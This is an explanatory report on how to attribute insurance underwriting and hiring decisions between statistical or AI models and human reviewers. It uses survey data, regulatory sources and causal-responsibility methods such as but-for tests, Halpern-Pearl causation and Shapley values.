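# Attributing decisions between algorithmic models and human reviewers in insurance underwriting and hiring

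## What the question asks, and how models and people share a decision

When an insurer or employer uses both a statistical model and a human reviewer to decide an application, attribution means working out how much each contributed to the outcome. Organisations usually answer that a person made the final decision, but this doesn't show whether the outcome would have changed if the model had produced a different score or if nobody had reviewed the case.

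A *model* here is any statistical or machine-learning system that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends, from a formula with a dozen variables to a large language model such as ChatGPT. The *reviewer* is the person who looks at a case and can confirm or change its outcome. In insurance, this is usually an underwriter, who decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms. In hiring, it is a recruiter or the manager filling the vacancy.

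### A bakery applies for property insurance

An imagined bakery has one shop, whose building and contents are worth $900,000. Its insurance agent fills in an online form. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), a test of AI systems on underwriting work, gives a fair idea of what such a form contains: the company's name and location, a description of what it does, its employees, revenue and payroll, its vehicles, and a basic description of the property. The insurer uses these details to work out whether it wants this kind of business at all (in trade terms, whether the bakery is "in appetite"), which industry code applies, and what policy limits and deductibles to offer.

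A model may then turn the same facts, plus outside data, into a *score*. A Casualty Actuarial Society (2008) seminar handout defined an underwriting score as several model factors scaled into one number, which insurers use to change the premium, set a threshold for eligibility, or both. An early product from the data supplier ISO gave each small business a score from 100 to 1,000, with 1,000 meaning the lowest likelihood of loss, and listed the variables, such as weather, crime or business finances, that had affected the score most (Claims Journal, 2005).

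A score has no effect until the insurer attaches actions to it. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Implementation strategy for commercial lines predictive models* (2011) describes a scheme for policy renewals that ranged from no renewal for the lowest scores to renewal with the largest discretionary discount for the highest. Feirer, an industry columnist, describes three possible actions for new small-business applications: decline, refer, or accept without an underwriter.

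Accepting an application without human review is called *straight-through processing*. *Governing the Edge* (2026), which presents an experimental underwriting system, applies the term to submissions that clear every check and reach a final decision "with no human touch". This is appealing because underwriters in many commercial portfolios spend 30 to 40% of their time on administrative work such as retyping data, according to a McKinsey estimate cited in the same paper. In *Determine Appetite Using the BSP*, a guide for agents from the small-business insurer biBERK, a clean application ends at a "Purchase" button that puts the policy in force when pressed.

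How common this is depends on what one counts. The Hartford's *2026 Letter to Shareholders* reported that the insurer's tool quotes over 75% of new business policies from admitted markets (those a state has licensed) "without human intervention". A quote is only an offer, though, and Coverager's *Hartford adds buy button to small business flow* pointed out that the figure doesn't show how many of those customers also got a policy without talking to anyone.

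Utica First's *Commercial Lines Underwriting Guide & Procedure Manual* (2024) grades each trade for hazard from 1 to 3. A bakery that only bakes is a 2, but one that also cooks with fryers or grills that give off grease-laden vapour is a 3. Agents can commit Utica First to a policy on their own authority only for grades 1 and 2, and only up to $1.5 million of building and contents at one location. A deep fryer alone would therefore send the bakery's application to an underwriter.

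*Referral* means sending a case to a reviewer because a rule or a model flags it. In biBERK's *Process a Referral*, the triggers include several locations, a large premium, and more past claims than the system's threshold. The agent can also force a referral by choosing "Submit to Underwriting" instead of "Purchase". AXIS's *AmWINS ACCESS INSURANCE SERVICES, LLC*, a set of guidelines for a partner firm, requires referral to the insurer for any building of 75,000 square feet or more. Most of these triggers are rules that someone wrote in advance and involve no prediction, so when staff report that "the system" referred a case, they are often describing a colleague's earlier decision.

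The underwriter reads the agent's account of the business and its claims history, asks questions, and may change the price that the system produced. The underwriter checks some details against a standard. Utica First, for example, wants no more than two losses per location in three years, each under $20,000. Other details require judgment, such as whether the owners are experienced, the finances are sound and the housekeeping is good. Some outcomes depend on neither the model nor judgment, as when biBERK declines a referral because it arrived without the required written explanation.

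Some systems also give the underwriter a *recommendation*, a proposed outcome for the case. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026), a language model returns "Bind", "Decline" or "Refer", with the supporting facts and any unresolved issues. Suppose the model returns "Decline" because of the fryer and two small fires. The underwriter calls the owner, learns that the shop has since installed an automatic extinguishing system, and accepts the bakery at a higher premium. This is an *override*, a reviewer's decision that differs from the model's recommendation. If the model had returned "Refer", the underwriter could not have overridden it, because "Refer" proposes no outcome.

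People still handle most of the larger and more unusual risks. According to Carrier Management (2024), this is because commercial properties differ from one another far more than small shops do, so they require underwriting expertise and engineering advice. The Hartford likewise says it makes individual underwriting and pricing decisions for its middle-sized and large accounts.

### A candidate applies for a job

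Hiring has fewer written rules about who sees what. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. The paper divides hiring into five stages: designing the job, sourcing candidates, screening them, interviewing, and making an offer. The interviews supply most of the details for a second imagined case, in which a woman and 299 other people apply for a sales job.

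A model may influence the decision before she applies, by helping to set what counts as a good interview answer. One director of recruitment has Google's Gemini transcribe the conversation in which a hiring manager describes the job. His team then uses AI to write the interview questions and scoring guides from the transcript, and he said that they "don't have to do too much beyond that".

At screening, a tool compares her résumé with the job description and returns a score, often a percentage match. One recruiter gets this score by asking ChatGPT and calls it "a helpful tip". If the software sorts all 300 applicants by score, the result is a *ranking*, and her place in it depends on the other applicants as well as her own résumé. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* distinguishes between using a score as one input among others, a screening cutoff, a ranking mechanism, or a major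 factor in who moves forward. In practice these uses overlap. A recruiter who starts at the top of the list and has time for forty files has in effect set a cutoff at fortieth place. If our applicant is 212th, the recruiter never reads her application, even though nobody decided that a score like hers was too low.

Other tools make recommendations. One senior recruiter in the study uses an AI agent that screens applicants and approves about 15% of them, and she said she can "almost blindly" move those people on to the next interview. She would be overriding the agent if she dropped an approved candidate or invited someone it had passed over to interview.

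Suppose our applicant does get an interview. Software records and summarizes it, and the recruiter puts the summary in the applicant's file for the hiring manager. A full transcript exists, but one recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to it. The hiring manager then chooses who gets an offer, and the company records that choice as the decision.

Surati and colleagues interviewed people who already used generative AI for hiring and relied on their accounts of their own work. This is good evidence that these habits exist, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

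### Authority, influence, liability and blame

Ask these recruiters who decides, and they mostly say that they do. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. The recruiter who moves candidates on almost blindly still felt in control, because "I am still the responsible one". That is a perfectly good answer to a different question. "Who decided?" runs together at least four:

- *Authority* is the formal power to set or change the outcome, whether or not anyone uses it.
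- *Influence* is the difference that a party's contribution made to the outcome, compared with what would have happened without it.
- *Liability* falls on whoever must answer for the outcome in law.
- *Blame* falls on whoever acted wrongly.

In a hypothetical case, a recruiter at a haulage firm is allowed to advance or reject any applicant. Each morning, a screening tool lists twenty of the previous day's applicants for her. She approves the list with one click, which also rejects everyone else, and she has not opened a file in a year. One day the tool misreads a well-qualified driver's employment dates and leaves him off the list.

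She had all the authority, but her review had no influence on his case. If the list had gone through without her review, the firm would still have rejected him. He would have gotten an interview if the tool's reading of his dates had been corrected, so the tool's output made the difference.

Neither answer automatically settles who is liable. The driver's complaint would most naturally be against the firm, rather than the recruiter or the tool, and the applicable law decides whether it succeeds. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (2026) that existing state insurance laws apply whether humans or algorithms make the decisions. An insurer therefore cannot avoid its obligations by showing that the model contributed most to a decision.

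Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done about it. If the recruiter had heard that the tool garbles dates and had a free afternoon to check, she bears much of the blame. If her manager gave her an hour for 400 applications and told her to trust the list, much of the blame shifts to the manager. The second situation is plausible, since Surati and colleagues heard repeatedly about pressure from above. One recruiter said, "The company is asking us to use it".

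A more careful recruiter in the same job might open every file, including those the tool left off, and still happen to agree with it every time for months. Her *agreement rate*, the share of final decisions that match the model's recommendation, would be 100%, the same as her colleague's. But she would have noticed the driver's dates. Until the tool makes a mistake that she would catch, the two recruiters' records are identical. Most of the difficulty of attribution arises because only a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different, distinguishes them.

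Conversely, an approved model can have little influence on decisions. A presentation in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Real World Challenges Using Predictive Models to Make Underwriting Decisions* (2014) describes a model for small workers' compensation accounts. The underwriters saw it as a black box and felt they had had no say in it. The vice president for underwriting approved the model but told them to price the way they wanted. If they followed that instruction, the model had almost no influence on the firm's prices.

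Much of what the industry publishes about the division of labour describes who has authority or what the software is for, and readers easily mistake this for a description of how much the model influences decisions. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes its system as support for triage and documentation, not intended to replace the underwriter's judgment. Deloitte wrote in *The rise of the exponential underwriter* that "the buck would still stop at the underwriter's desk". Both may be right. The "Bind, Decline or Refer" system goes further and was designed without any output field that could trigger a binding action. This removes the model's authority completely, but a tired underwriter who reads the word "Decline" may still follow it.

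### Who needs the answer

A rejected applicant needs to know what to contest. If a wrong date in the data caused the rejection, the remedy is to correct the date and ask for a new score. If an underwriter or recruiter rejected the application after weighing the facts, correcting the data may change nothing, and the applicant has to argue the merits. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that one speaker, Kochenburger, told regulators that consumers lack rights over how insurers use AI in underwriting and claims. Without such rights, applicants may never find out whether bad data or a person's judgment led to their rejection.

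An employer's or insurer's immediate worry is being unable to explain a decision when it has to. TechTarget advises employers to keep enough of a record to reconstruct what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where human judgment came in. Firms also have a management interest in knowing how much reviewers change. If a review never changes anything, the firm is wasting money on it or relying on a safeguard it does not have. Testing the model alone is not enough to judge a firm's decisions when its reviewers change a great deal.

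The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, suggested leaving algorithms that make no autonomous decisions out of a new questionnaire for examining insurers, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). Amanda Theisen of Iowa answered that such systems might not make decisions but do influence them, and the working group kept them in. Under the proposed change, an insurer could have kept a model out of the questionnaire by adding a person who merely approved its outputs. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators are also examining who can challenge a model's output and who can step in when its performance deteriorates.

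A screening tool saves the most time when the customer stops checking its output, but its vendor is safest describing it as an aid to a person who checks everything. Evidence of how customers use the tool could undercut either the claim that it saves time or the claim that a person checks its output. Vendors may soon face questions too. PYMNTS also reports that in August 2026 another NAIC group was reviewing comments on a proposed framework for the outside data and models that insurers use in pricing and underwriting.

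All of them need someone to measure how much the model and the reviewer each influence decisions, both in single cases and across many. They also need to know why organisations so often have no such measurement. Measurement alone cannot settle how much influence each ought to have, because a model that determines nearly every outcome may make better or worse decisions than the reviewer would.

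## Finding every point where the model acts

An attribution starts with a list of every stage at which an application can stop, stall or change. For each stage, the list needs to show what the model did and what the person saw and could change. A recruiter, for example, has no influence on an application she never sees, however carefully she reads the others. Without the list, people tend to describe only the last stage, because that is where someone signs.

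US insurance regulators already sort models in a similar way. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from a survey that 14 states ran in 2023, uses three labels. A model *automates* if it runs without human intervention, *augments* if it suggests an answer to a person who decides, and *supports* if it provides information without suggesting an answer. These labels are useful shorthand, but more than one can apply to the same model, which might reject some applicants automatically and only give a recruiter information about the rest. The list therefore has to be organized by stage rather than by model.

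### The stages of hiring

A typical arrangement looks like this, though employers differ and few use a model at every stage.

| Stage | What the model or rule does | What the recruiter sees | What the recruiter can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert targeting | Picks who sees the job advert | Only the people who apply | The audience settings, before the advert runs |
| Knock-out questions | Rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer | Usually only the people who passed | The questions, or a single rejection if she goes looking for it |
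| Ranking | Scores applicants and sorts them | A list, best score first | Whom to open, invite or reject |
| Generated summary | Condenses a résumé or an interview | The summary, with the original a click away | Her own conclusion, but not a fact she never sees |
| Interview scoring | Grades recorded answers | A grade beside each name | Who goes forward |

Advert targeting is easy to forget because it produces no rejected applicants. People who never saw the advert don't appear in the employer's records, so any percentage calculated from the applicants leaves them out.

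Many knock-out questions, such as "Do you hold a driving licence?", are fixed rules with no model behind them, as are most referral triggers. Knock-out questions still belong on the list because they remove applicants before any recruiter sees them.

A recruiter can check a model's score against the résumé, but if she reads only the model's summary, she can't tell what it left out. If the summary omits the two years an applicant spent running a shop, she may reject him for lack of sales experience. She made that decision herself, but the model selected the facts she based it on.

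The list should also separate what the recruiter saw from what she could have seen. In the earlier example, the recruiter could have opened the file of the sales applicant ranked 212th, but she stopped at the fortieth applicant. That stage should be recorded as "available, not opened".

### A thousand applicants and ten hires

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten sales jobs. A model scores them all and removes the lowest 800. A recruiter reads the other 200 applications and hires ten people. The employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, but the model made 800 of the 990 rejections (81%) without human review. The recruiter made the other 190.

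The 81% is the share of rejections that nobody reviewed, not the share that the model caused. With ten jobs to fill, any method would have rejected 990 people. If the recruiter had read all 1,000 applications, at most ten of the 800 people could have gotten a job. But the model determined whether a person would read each of the 800 applications. Anyone attributing a decision therefore has to specify the outcome they are explaining, because the model can have far more influence on whose application gets read than on who gets hired.

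The model can also influence who is hired from the remaining 200 through the order in which they are listed. Suppose the software lists them from highest score to lowest, and the recruiter makes offers as she reads. One in five meets her standard, and these 40 people are spread evenly down the list, so she has her ten hires by the fiftieth file and stops. No person has then reviewed 950 of the 990 rejected applicants (96%), and 30 people who met her standard were rejected because of their place in the list. If the software had reversed the list, she would have hired ten different people by the same standard.

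Even a recruiter who opens all 200 files can end up with much the same result if she fills her interview slots early and then holds candidates further down the list to a higher standard.

An even spread means the score was unrelated to what this recruiter was looking for. With a better score, most of the 40 would be near the top, and reading in order would be a sensible use of her time. The ranking would still influence whom she hired, and whether that is welcome depends on how good the score is.

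### The stages of underwriting

| Stage | What the model or rule does | What the underwriter sees | What the underwriter can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission triage | Sorts applications by fit or expected profit | A queue in the model's order | Which to open first |
| Straight-through processing | Approves or declines | Nothing, unless someone samples cases afterwards | The rules, in advance |
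| Referral | Flags a case for review | The flagged case, often with the reason | The outcome of that case |
| Pricing | Calculates a premium | The premium and some of its inputs | The premium, within limits |
| Non-renewal list | Picks policies to drop when they expire | The policies on the list | Whether each one stays on it |

Triage works much like the recruiter's ranked list. If an application sits at the bottom of the queue long enough, the broker may place the business with another insurer. The first insurer never declined the application, so its records contain no decision to attribute.

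Approvals and declines in straight-through processing need separate entries. One insurer might approve applications automatically and send every proposed decline to an underwriter, while another declines automatically and sends every proposed approval to an underwriter. Both could report the same share of applications handled without a person, even though only the first has a person review its declines.

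A referral rule has much of its influence on the cases it doesn't refer. If the rule misses the bakery's fryer, the underwriter gets no chance to object.

The list should include limits on what a reviewer can change, as an example from pricing shows. Suppose the model prices the bakery at $6,000 and the insurer lets the underwriter move that figure by up to 15% either way. She visits, dislikes the housekeeping, and wants to charge $7,500, but the most she can charge is $6,900. Her use of the full 15% will look like strong human influence in the file, but the model's price and the limit together kept the premium $600 below the one she wanted.

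Non-renewal lists reverse the pattern of the hiring example. Suppose a home insurer has 20,000 policies up for renewal. A model picks out 400 from photographs of roofs, and an underwriter checks each one, keeps 60 and drops 340. A person reviews every non-renewal, so the share without a reviewer is zero, compared with 81% in the hiring example. But the underwriter can't in practice add anyone to the list, so a homeowner the model misses is at no risk of losing cover, however bad the roof.

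Between 2018 and 2024, the rate at which insurers chose not to renew home policies rose by 96% to 216%, depending on the region, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC releases first-of-its-kind national analysis of homeowners insurance market trends*. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reports that homeowners insurers use or plan to use models to process renewals. The number of non-renewals that started with a model is unknown.

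### How widely insurers and employers use models

The best counts for insurance come from the NAIC's surveys, which states ran under their legal powers to examine insurers. The surveys are getting old, since the car insurance survey dates from 2021 and the home and life surveys from 2022 and 2023. In *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, Vermont's insurance commissioner, Kevin Gaffney (2023), reported that 91 of 194 home insurers (47%) were using models in underwriting. These insurers used models mostly to deny applications automatically, to inform denials that a person decides, and to check policy details. In the earlier car survey, only 34 of 193 insurers reported using models in underwriting.

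Both surveys left out generalized linear models, a standard statistical technique in insurance pricing, so they undercount models as this report defines them. The life survey included these linear models but left out scorecards that convert an applicant's characteristics into a decision by fixed rules.

In pricing and underwriting, 48% of life insurers' models automated decisions, against 47% in home and 38% in car insurance, according to Gaffney (2023), in *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results*. The averages hide large differences between stages. These are the numbers of models that life insurers reported for each use:

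| Use in life insurance | Automates | Augments | Supports | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortening the time to issue a policy | 32 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Automated approval or denial | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Input to non-automated approval or denial | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Assigning a risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Setting pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 |

The third row is the most useful for attribution. It covers 38 models that feed decisions insurers call non-automated, yet insurers reported that 11 of these models run with no human intervention. Presumably a model completes an earlier step alone, and an underwriter then makes the final decision. Models also usually assign an applicant's risk class, the group whose rates the applicant will pay, without a person.

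Counts of models don't show how many applications each model handled. Of 94 life insurers, 55 said they didn't track which contracts they had issued using AI and which had gone through full underwriting. Eighteen of the 94 were only planning or exploring the use of AI and had nothing to track yet. Even if all 18 answered no, so did at least 37 of the 76 already using AI. NAIC staff thought it highly likely that companies were tracking this manually.

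Newer figures are less detailed. *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that only about 20% of insurers considered themselves advanced in implementing AI, based on a 2026 survey by AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength. Better counts may come from a questionnaire for examining insurers that NAIC working group members have been revising and 12 states have tried out. Under the August 2026 draft, insurers would report how many AI systems they use in each area, including marketing, underwriting and claims, and how many of their models directly affect consumers. The draft defines a direct effect as automating or augmenting a decision, so an insurer could leave a triage model out of the second count by arguing that it only sorts a queue and is therefore "support".

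For hiring, no regulator has published comparable counts. SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it somewhere in human resources. Common uses included parsing résumés, scheduling interviews and placing job adverts. The results don't show how often software rejects applicants.

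A survey by Resume Genius, which sells résumé tools, did ask about that. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80% of hiring managers said they used AI, 19% said it screened out some candidates using rules people had set, and 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. These numbers are weak evidence because the company has an interest in making applicants worry about software.

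Employers also seem to underreport automation without meaning to. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concluded that many employers with automated recruitment were probably making some decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Most of these employers had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers had volunteered, so the findings can't give a rate for employers in general. But they show why a survey that asks employers whether a person decides will probably overstate how often a person does.

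The ICO also told employers to apply human review consistently to every candidate within a stage. An entry in the stage list such as "a recruiter reviews applications" is therefore too vague, because it doesn't specify which applications. Employers are likely to need such lists more, since 70% of those in an Institute of Student Employers survey expected to use more automation in recruitment over the next five years, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

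### The people behind the model

People made the choices that determine what the model does, although the stage list has so far treated the model as one party and the reviewer as the other.

Someone chose the outcome that the model predicts. A model for sales jobs could predict first-year sales, whether a new hire stays for a year, or whether a recruiter would invite the applicant to interview, and each choice would rank different people at the top. In insurance, a bakery with frequent small claims scores badly under a model that predicts the chance of a claim, and much better under one that predicts the total cost.

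Past human decisions can also affect the model through its *labels*, the past results from which it learns. Suppose a vendor trains a model on an employer's old applications, using "invited to interview" as the label. The recruiters invited 12% of applicants with unbroken careers, but only 4% of equally qualified applicants who had taken a few years out. A model that predicts invitations accurately will therefore give the second group about a third of the first group's chance. A recruiter who left the company in 2022 can still influence its rejections in 2026.

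Labels that record outcomes copy the recruiters' preferences less directly, but they also depend on past decisions. An employer has sales figures only for people it hired, and an insurer has claims only from businesses it covered. If an insurer's underwriters turned away every bakery with a fryer for ten years, its own data contain no such bakeries, and the model has to extrapolate from other businesses to score one.

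The customer usually decides where the cut-off goes. In the thousand-applicant example, the manager might have set it at 200 because one recruiter can read 200 files in a week. A recruiter would have read the application of the person ranked 250th if the model had scored her a little higher, or if the manager had assigned a second recruiter. Saying only that the model screened her out therefore omits the effect of staffing.

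Sometimes nobody at the company chooses the pass mark. If a hiring tool arrives with a pass mark of 70 and the employer never changes it, the vendor's staff have in effect set the employer's hiring standard, whoever is liable for it. Gaffney reported that outside suppliers built 54% of the pricing and underwriting models in the life insurance survey. For high-risk models, the NAIC draft includes questions about who developed the model, which version is in use, when the insurer introduced it and whether the insurer can modify it. The version matters because a vendor's change can affect how a system behaves even when the insurer has changed nothing, as Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the working group in August 2026.

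A rejection might have the following history. Between 2017 and 2022, recruiters decided whom to invite. In 2023, a vendor's engineers chose to predict those invitations. In 2024, a director of human resources bought the tool and left the pass mark unchanged. In June 2026, the tool rejected an applicant without human review. Whether the model or a person rejected her is therefore partly a question of which people decided, and when.

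Human choices explain only part of what a model does. The screening tool at the haulage firm misread a driver's employment dates, though no engineer, manager or recruiter had decided that it should. To find that mistake, someone would have to compare the driver's application with the dates the tool extracted from it, because tracing the human choices behind the tool would not reveal it.

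## Attributing a single decision

Suppose the insurer declines the bakery, and the owner asks whether the model or the underwriter was the cause. The usual starting point is the *but-for test*, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this the standard test in law, though legal causation has further rules. Applying the test to the bakery means determining whether the insurer would still have declined if the score had been different, and whether it would still have declined if the underwriter had judged the case differently.

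Whether a different score would have changed the decision depends on which score is used for comparison. Raising the bakery's score from 410 to 420 might not change the insurer's decision, but raising it to 700 might. The right comparison depends on the complaint. If the owner says the insurer has the wrong age for the building, the comparison is with the score the model would have given using the correct age. If the owner objects to scoring altogether, the comparison is with a decision made without a score.

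An analyst who changes the score also has to let the later stages respond. With a score of 700, the bakery might not have been referred, or the underwriter might have treated two small fires as bad luck. If the analyst holds the underwriter's decision fixed, the score will always appear to have made no difference, because that decision comes last.

### When both would have declined alone

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the insurer declines any application that either the model or the underwriter flags, and both flag the bakery's. If only one of them had flagged it, the insurer would still have declined it. By the but-for test, then, neither flag caused the decline, yet the bakery would have gotten cover if both had been absent. This is called *overdetermination*. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an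 arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough to start it.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed an account of *actual causation*, the causes of one particular event, partly to deal with such cases. The analyst lists the relevant variables, here the model's flag, the underwriter's flag and the decline, and how each depends on the others. The analyst then repeats the but-for test while supposing that some of the other variables had been different. If the underwriter had not flagged the bakery, the decline would have depended on the model's flag, so the model's flag counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the underwriter's. Further conditions rule out suppositions that would make irrelevant events count as causes.

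Halpern's stricter 2015 revision lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The two flags together are then the cause of the decline, and each flag is only part of that cause.

The revision also handles cases in which one party decides before the other can act. Suppose the model declines the bakery overnight, and the underwriter, who would have declined it too, never sees the file. Under the but-for test, the model again made no difference. But the underwriter did not actually decline anything. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the model's flag, there is no decline, so the flag was the cause. This only works if the records show who or what closed the file. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes the general point that the analysis must include a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the real cause.

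*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls these definitions by far the most influential, but counts dozens of papers that try to improve on them and itself considers twelve formal definitions. Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Two people could agree on every fact about the bakery and still disagree about the cause because one treats the referral rule as a possible cause and the other as background. Halpern proved that any single but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions of his and Pearl's definition. A positive result from the but-for test is therefore fairly safe, and the full definitions are needed only when the result is negative.

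### Degrees of responsibility and percentage shares

Saying that both flags are causes doesn't show how close each came to being decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this with a *degree of responsibility*, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A factor that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters was decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/6.

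If the insurer declines only when both the model and the underwriter flag a case, removing either flag would have prevented the bakery's decline, so each flag has a responsibility of 1. If either flag is enough for a decline, removing one changes the outcome only if the other is also removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If a fixed rule against fryers would also have been enough, the two flags and the rule each have a responsibility of 1/3.

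Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score measures influence. They deliberately left out intentions, so a responsibility of 1 doesn't imply blame or liability. The measure is crude, as Halpern admits, because it counts changes without weighing them. Changing the mind of an underwriter who was barely inclined to decline counts the same as changing the mind of one who was certain.

Managers may prefer shares that add up to 100%, which the *Shapley value* provides. It is a method from game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use it to divide blame within a group. It is the only method that meets their three requirements: the shares add up to the group's total blame, renaming the members changes nothing, and a member who contributes more to every possible subgroup never gets a smaller share.

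The model's and the underwriter's shares of a decision are the average changes their flags make to the outcome across the two orders in which the flags can be added. A decline counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and the calculation starts from a default outcome in which neither party has flagged the case. If a decline needs both flags, the second flag added makes the whole difference, so each party gets 1/2. Each party also gets 1/2 if either flag is enough, because the first flag added then makes the whole difference.

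The owner needs to know whether removing one flag would have been enough to get cover, and an insurer that reported "50% model, 50% underwriter" would not tell them.

The default outcome also needs justifying. If an insurer accepts every application that neither the model nor the reviewer flags, the default is acceptance, and a decline can be divided between the two. In hiring, the default is often rejection. An employer with 300 applicants for one job, for example, may reject everyone whom neither the model nor the recruiter recommends. The shares in an ordinary rejection then add up to zero, because the outcome is the same as the default. To divide that rejection between the model and the recruiter, someone would have to choose and justify a different default, such as interviewing every applicant.

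Friedenberg and Halpern also report an objection to dividing responsibility at all. In 1968, Cooper compared a group's responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount contributed by each. The comparison fits an underwriter who interprets two fires in light of a score she has just seen.

### When the reviewer may override

In the most common arrangement, the model recommends an outcome and the reviewer may override it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) describes a medical version, in which an AI system suggests a treatment and the clinician sees both the patient's condition and the suggestion before deciding whether to override it. The reviewer's judgement therefore depends partly on the model's output, whereas the two were independent when each party flagged cases separately.

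Suppose the model recommends declining the bakery and the underwriter lets the recommendation stand. The bakery would have gotten cover if the model had recommended acceptance or if she had objected. The recommendation and her failure to object are therefore both but-for causes, and each has a responsibility of 1. These correctly add up to 200 percent, because the decision depended entirely on each cause.

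An underwriter's failure to object can count as a cause of a decision. Halpern discusses a doctor who forgets to treat a patient, who then stays ill. The doctor's omission seems to be a cause, but 99 other doctors in the hospital didn't treat the patient either. Halpern separates them by what normally happens: doctors treat the patients assigned to them and leave the others alone. Likewise, the assigned underwriter's failure to object counts as a cause, but that of a colleague who merely had access to the file does not. However, "normal" can mean either what people usually do or what they are supposed to do, and these differ in an office where nobody ever objects.

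A reviewer's causal role in a decision depends on what her review is compared with. The one-click review by the haulage firm's recruiter added nothing compared with no review, since the driver would have been rejected without it. But she could have prevented the rejection by opening his file and objecting, which would have gotten him an interview, so her failure to object was a but-for cause.

| Arrangement | But-for causes | Responsibility (model, reviewer) | Shapley share (model, reviewer) |
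|---|---|---|---|
| A decline needs both flags | Both | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Either flag is enough | Neither | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Reviewer lets a recommendation stand, compared with objecting | Both | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Reviewer lets a recommendation stand, compared with no review | Model only | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

The last two rows can describe the same case. They assume that the reviewer would have gone along with a favourable recommendation too.

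Some definitions of responsibility favour one side from the start. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) treats someone as responsible if they had an available action that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever the others did. The recruiter had such an action because she could override the tool, but the tool had none because she could have rejected the driver even if it had listed him. By this definition she is responsible for every rejection on the list, including those in files she never opened, so the definition measures something closer to authority than to influence.

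When a model refers only some cases to a reviewer, a different comparison is needed. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) compares the actual process with one in which a person decides every case. It calls a bad outcome avoidable if it would not have occurred in the all-human process, and inevitable if it would. If straight-through processing wrongly declines the bakery and an underwriter would have accepted it, the paper assigns responsibility to the model and to whoever designed the referral mechanism. If the model refers the case and the underwriter makes a mistake she would also have made in the all-human process, the paper assigns responsibility to her.

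They also hold the model and the designer responsible when the model makes a mistake on a case it didn't refer to a person, even if the person would have made the same mistake. They concede that this may seem counterintuitive, since a referral wouldn't have changed the outcome. This part of their scheme reflects a view of how such systems ought to work, so it can't be used to measure influence.

### Replaying the whole process

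Most real processes have more than two parts, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with each part added. *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) automates this testing for recommender systems, which choose films or products to show each user. Its test system resembles a recruitment pipeline. Nine search methods each nominate up to 200 items, a rule combines the nominations, and a ranking model picks the ten the user sees. To explain one result, the audit program reruns the process with each of the 512 combinations of search methods switched on or off, and finds Chockler and Halpern's k for each method.

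In one example, the ranking model placed *Mary Poppins* 15th for a user, outside the top ten. Switching off one of the search methods made no difference by itself. The film was also missing with three other methods switched off, but switching off this one as well brought it in at sixth place. So k was 3 and the method's responsibility was 1/4. The method had kept the film out by supporting its competitors, and had never nominated *Mary Poppins* itself. A hiring tool could similarly keep an applicant out by overrating other people, and nothing in her own file would reveal it.

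Li and colleagues ran the audit on 258,809 cases from film and shopping data. Switching off one component at a time detected only 0.36% to 7.45% of the instances in which a component was responsible, depending on the data and the version of the system. Getting the same result without the model is therefore weak evidence that the model had no influence, at least where several components overlap. Shapley values were also unreliable. Among exclusions for which some component was responsible, the component with the largest Shapley value was responsible only 25% to 61% of the time.

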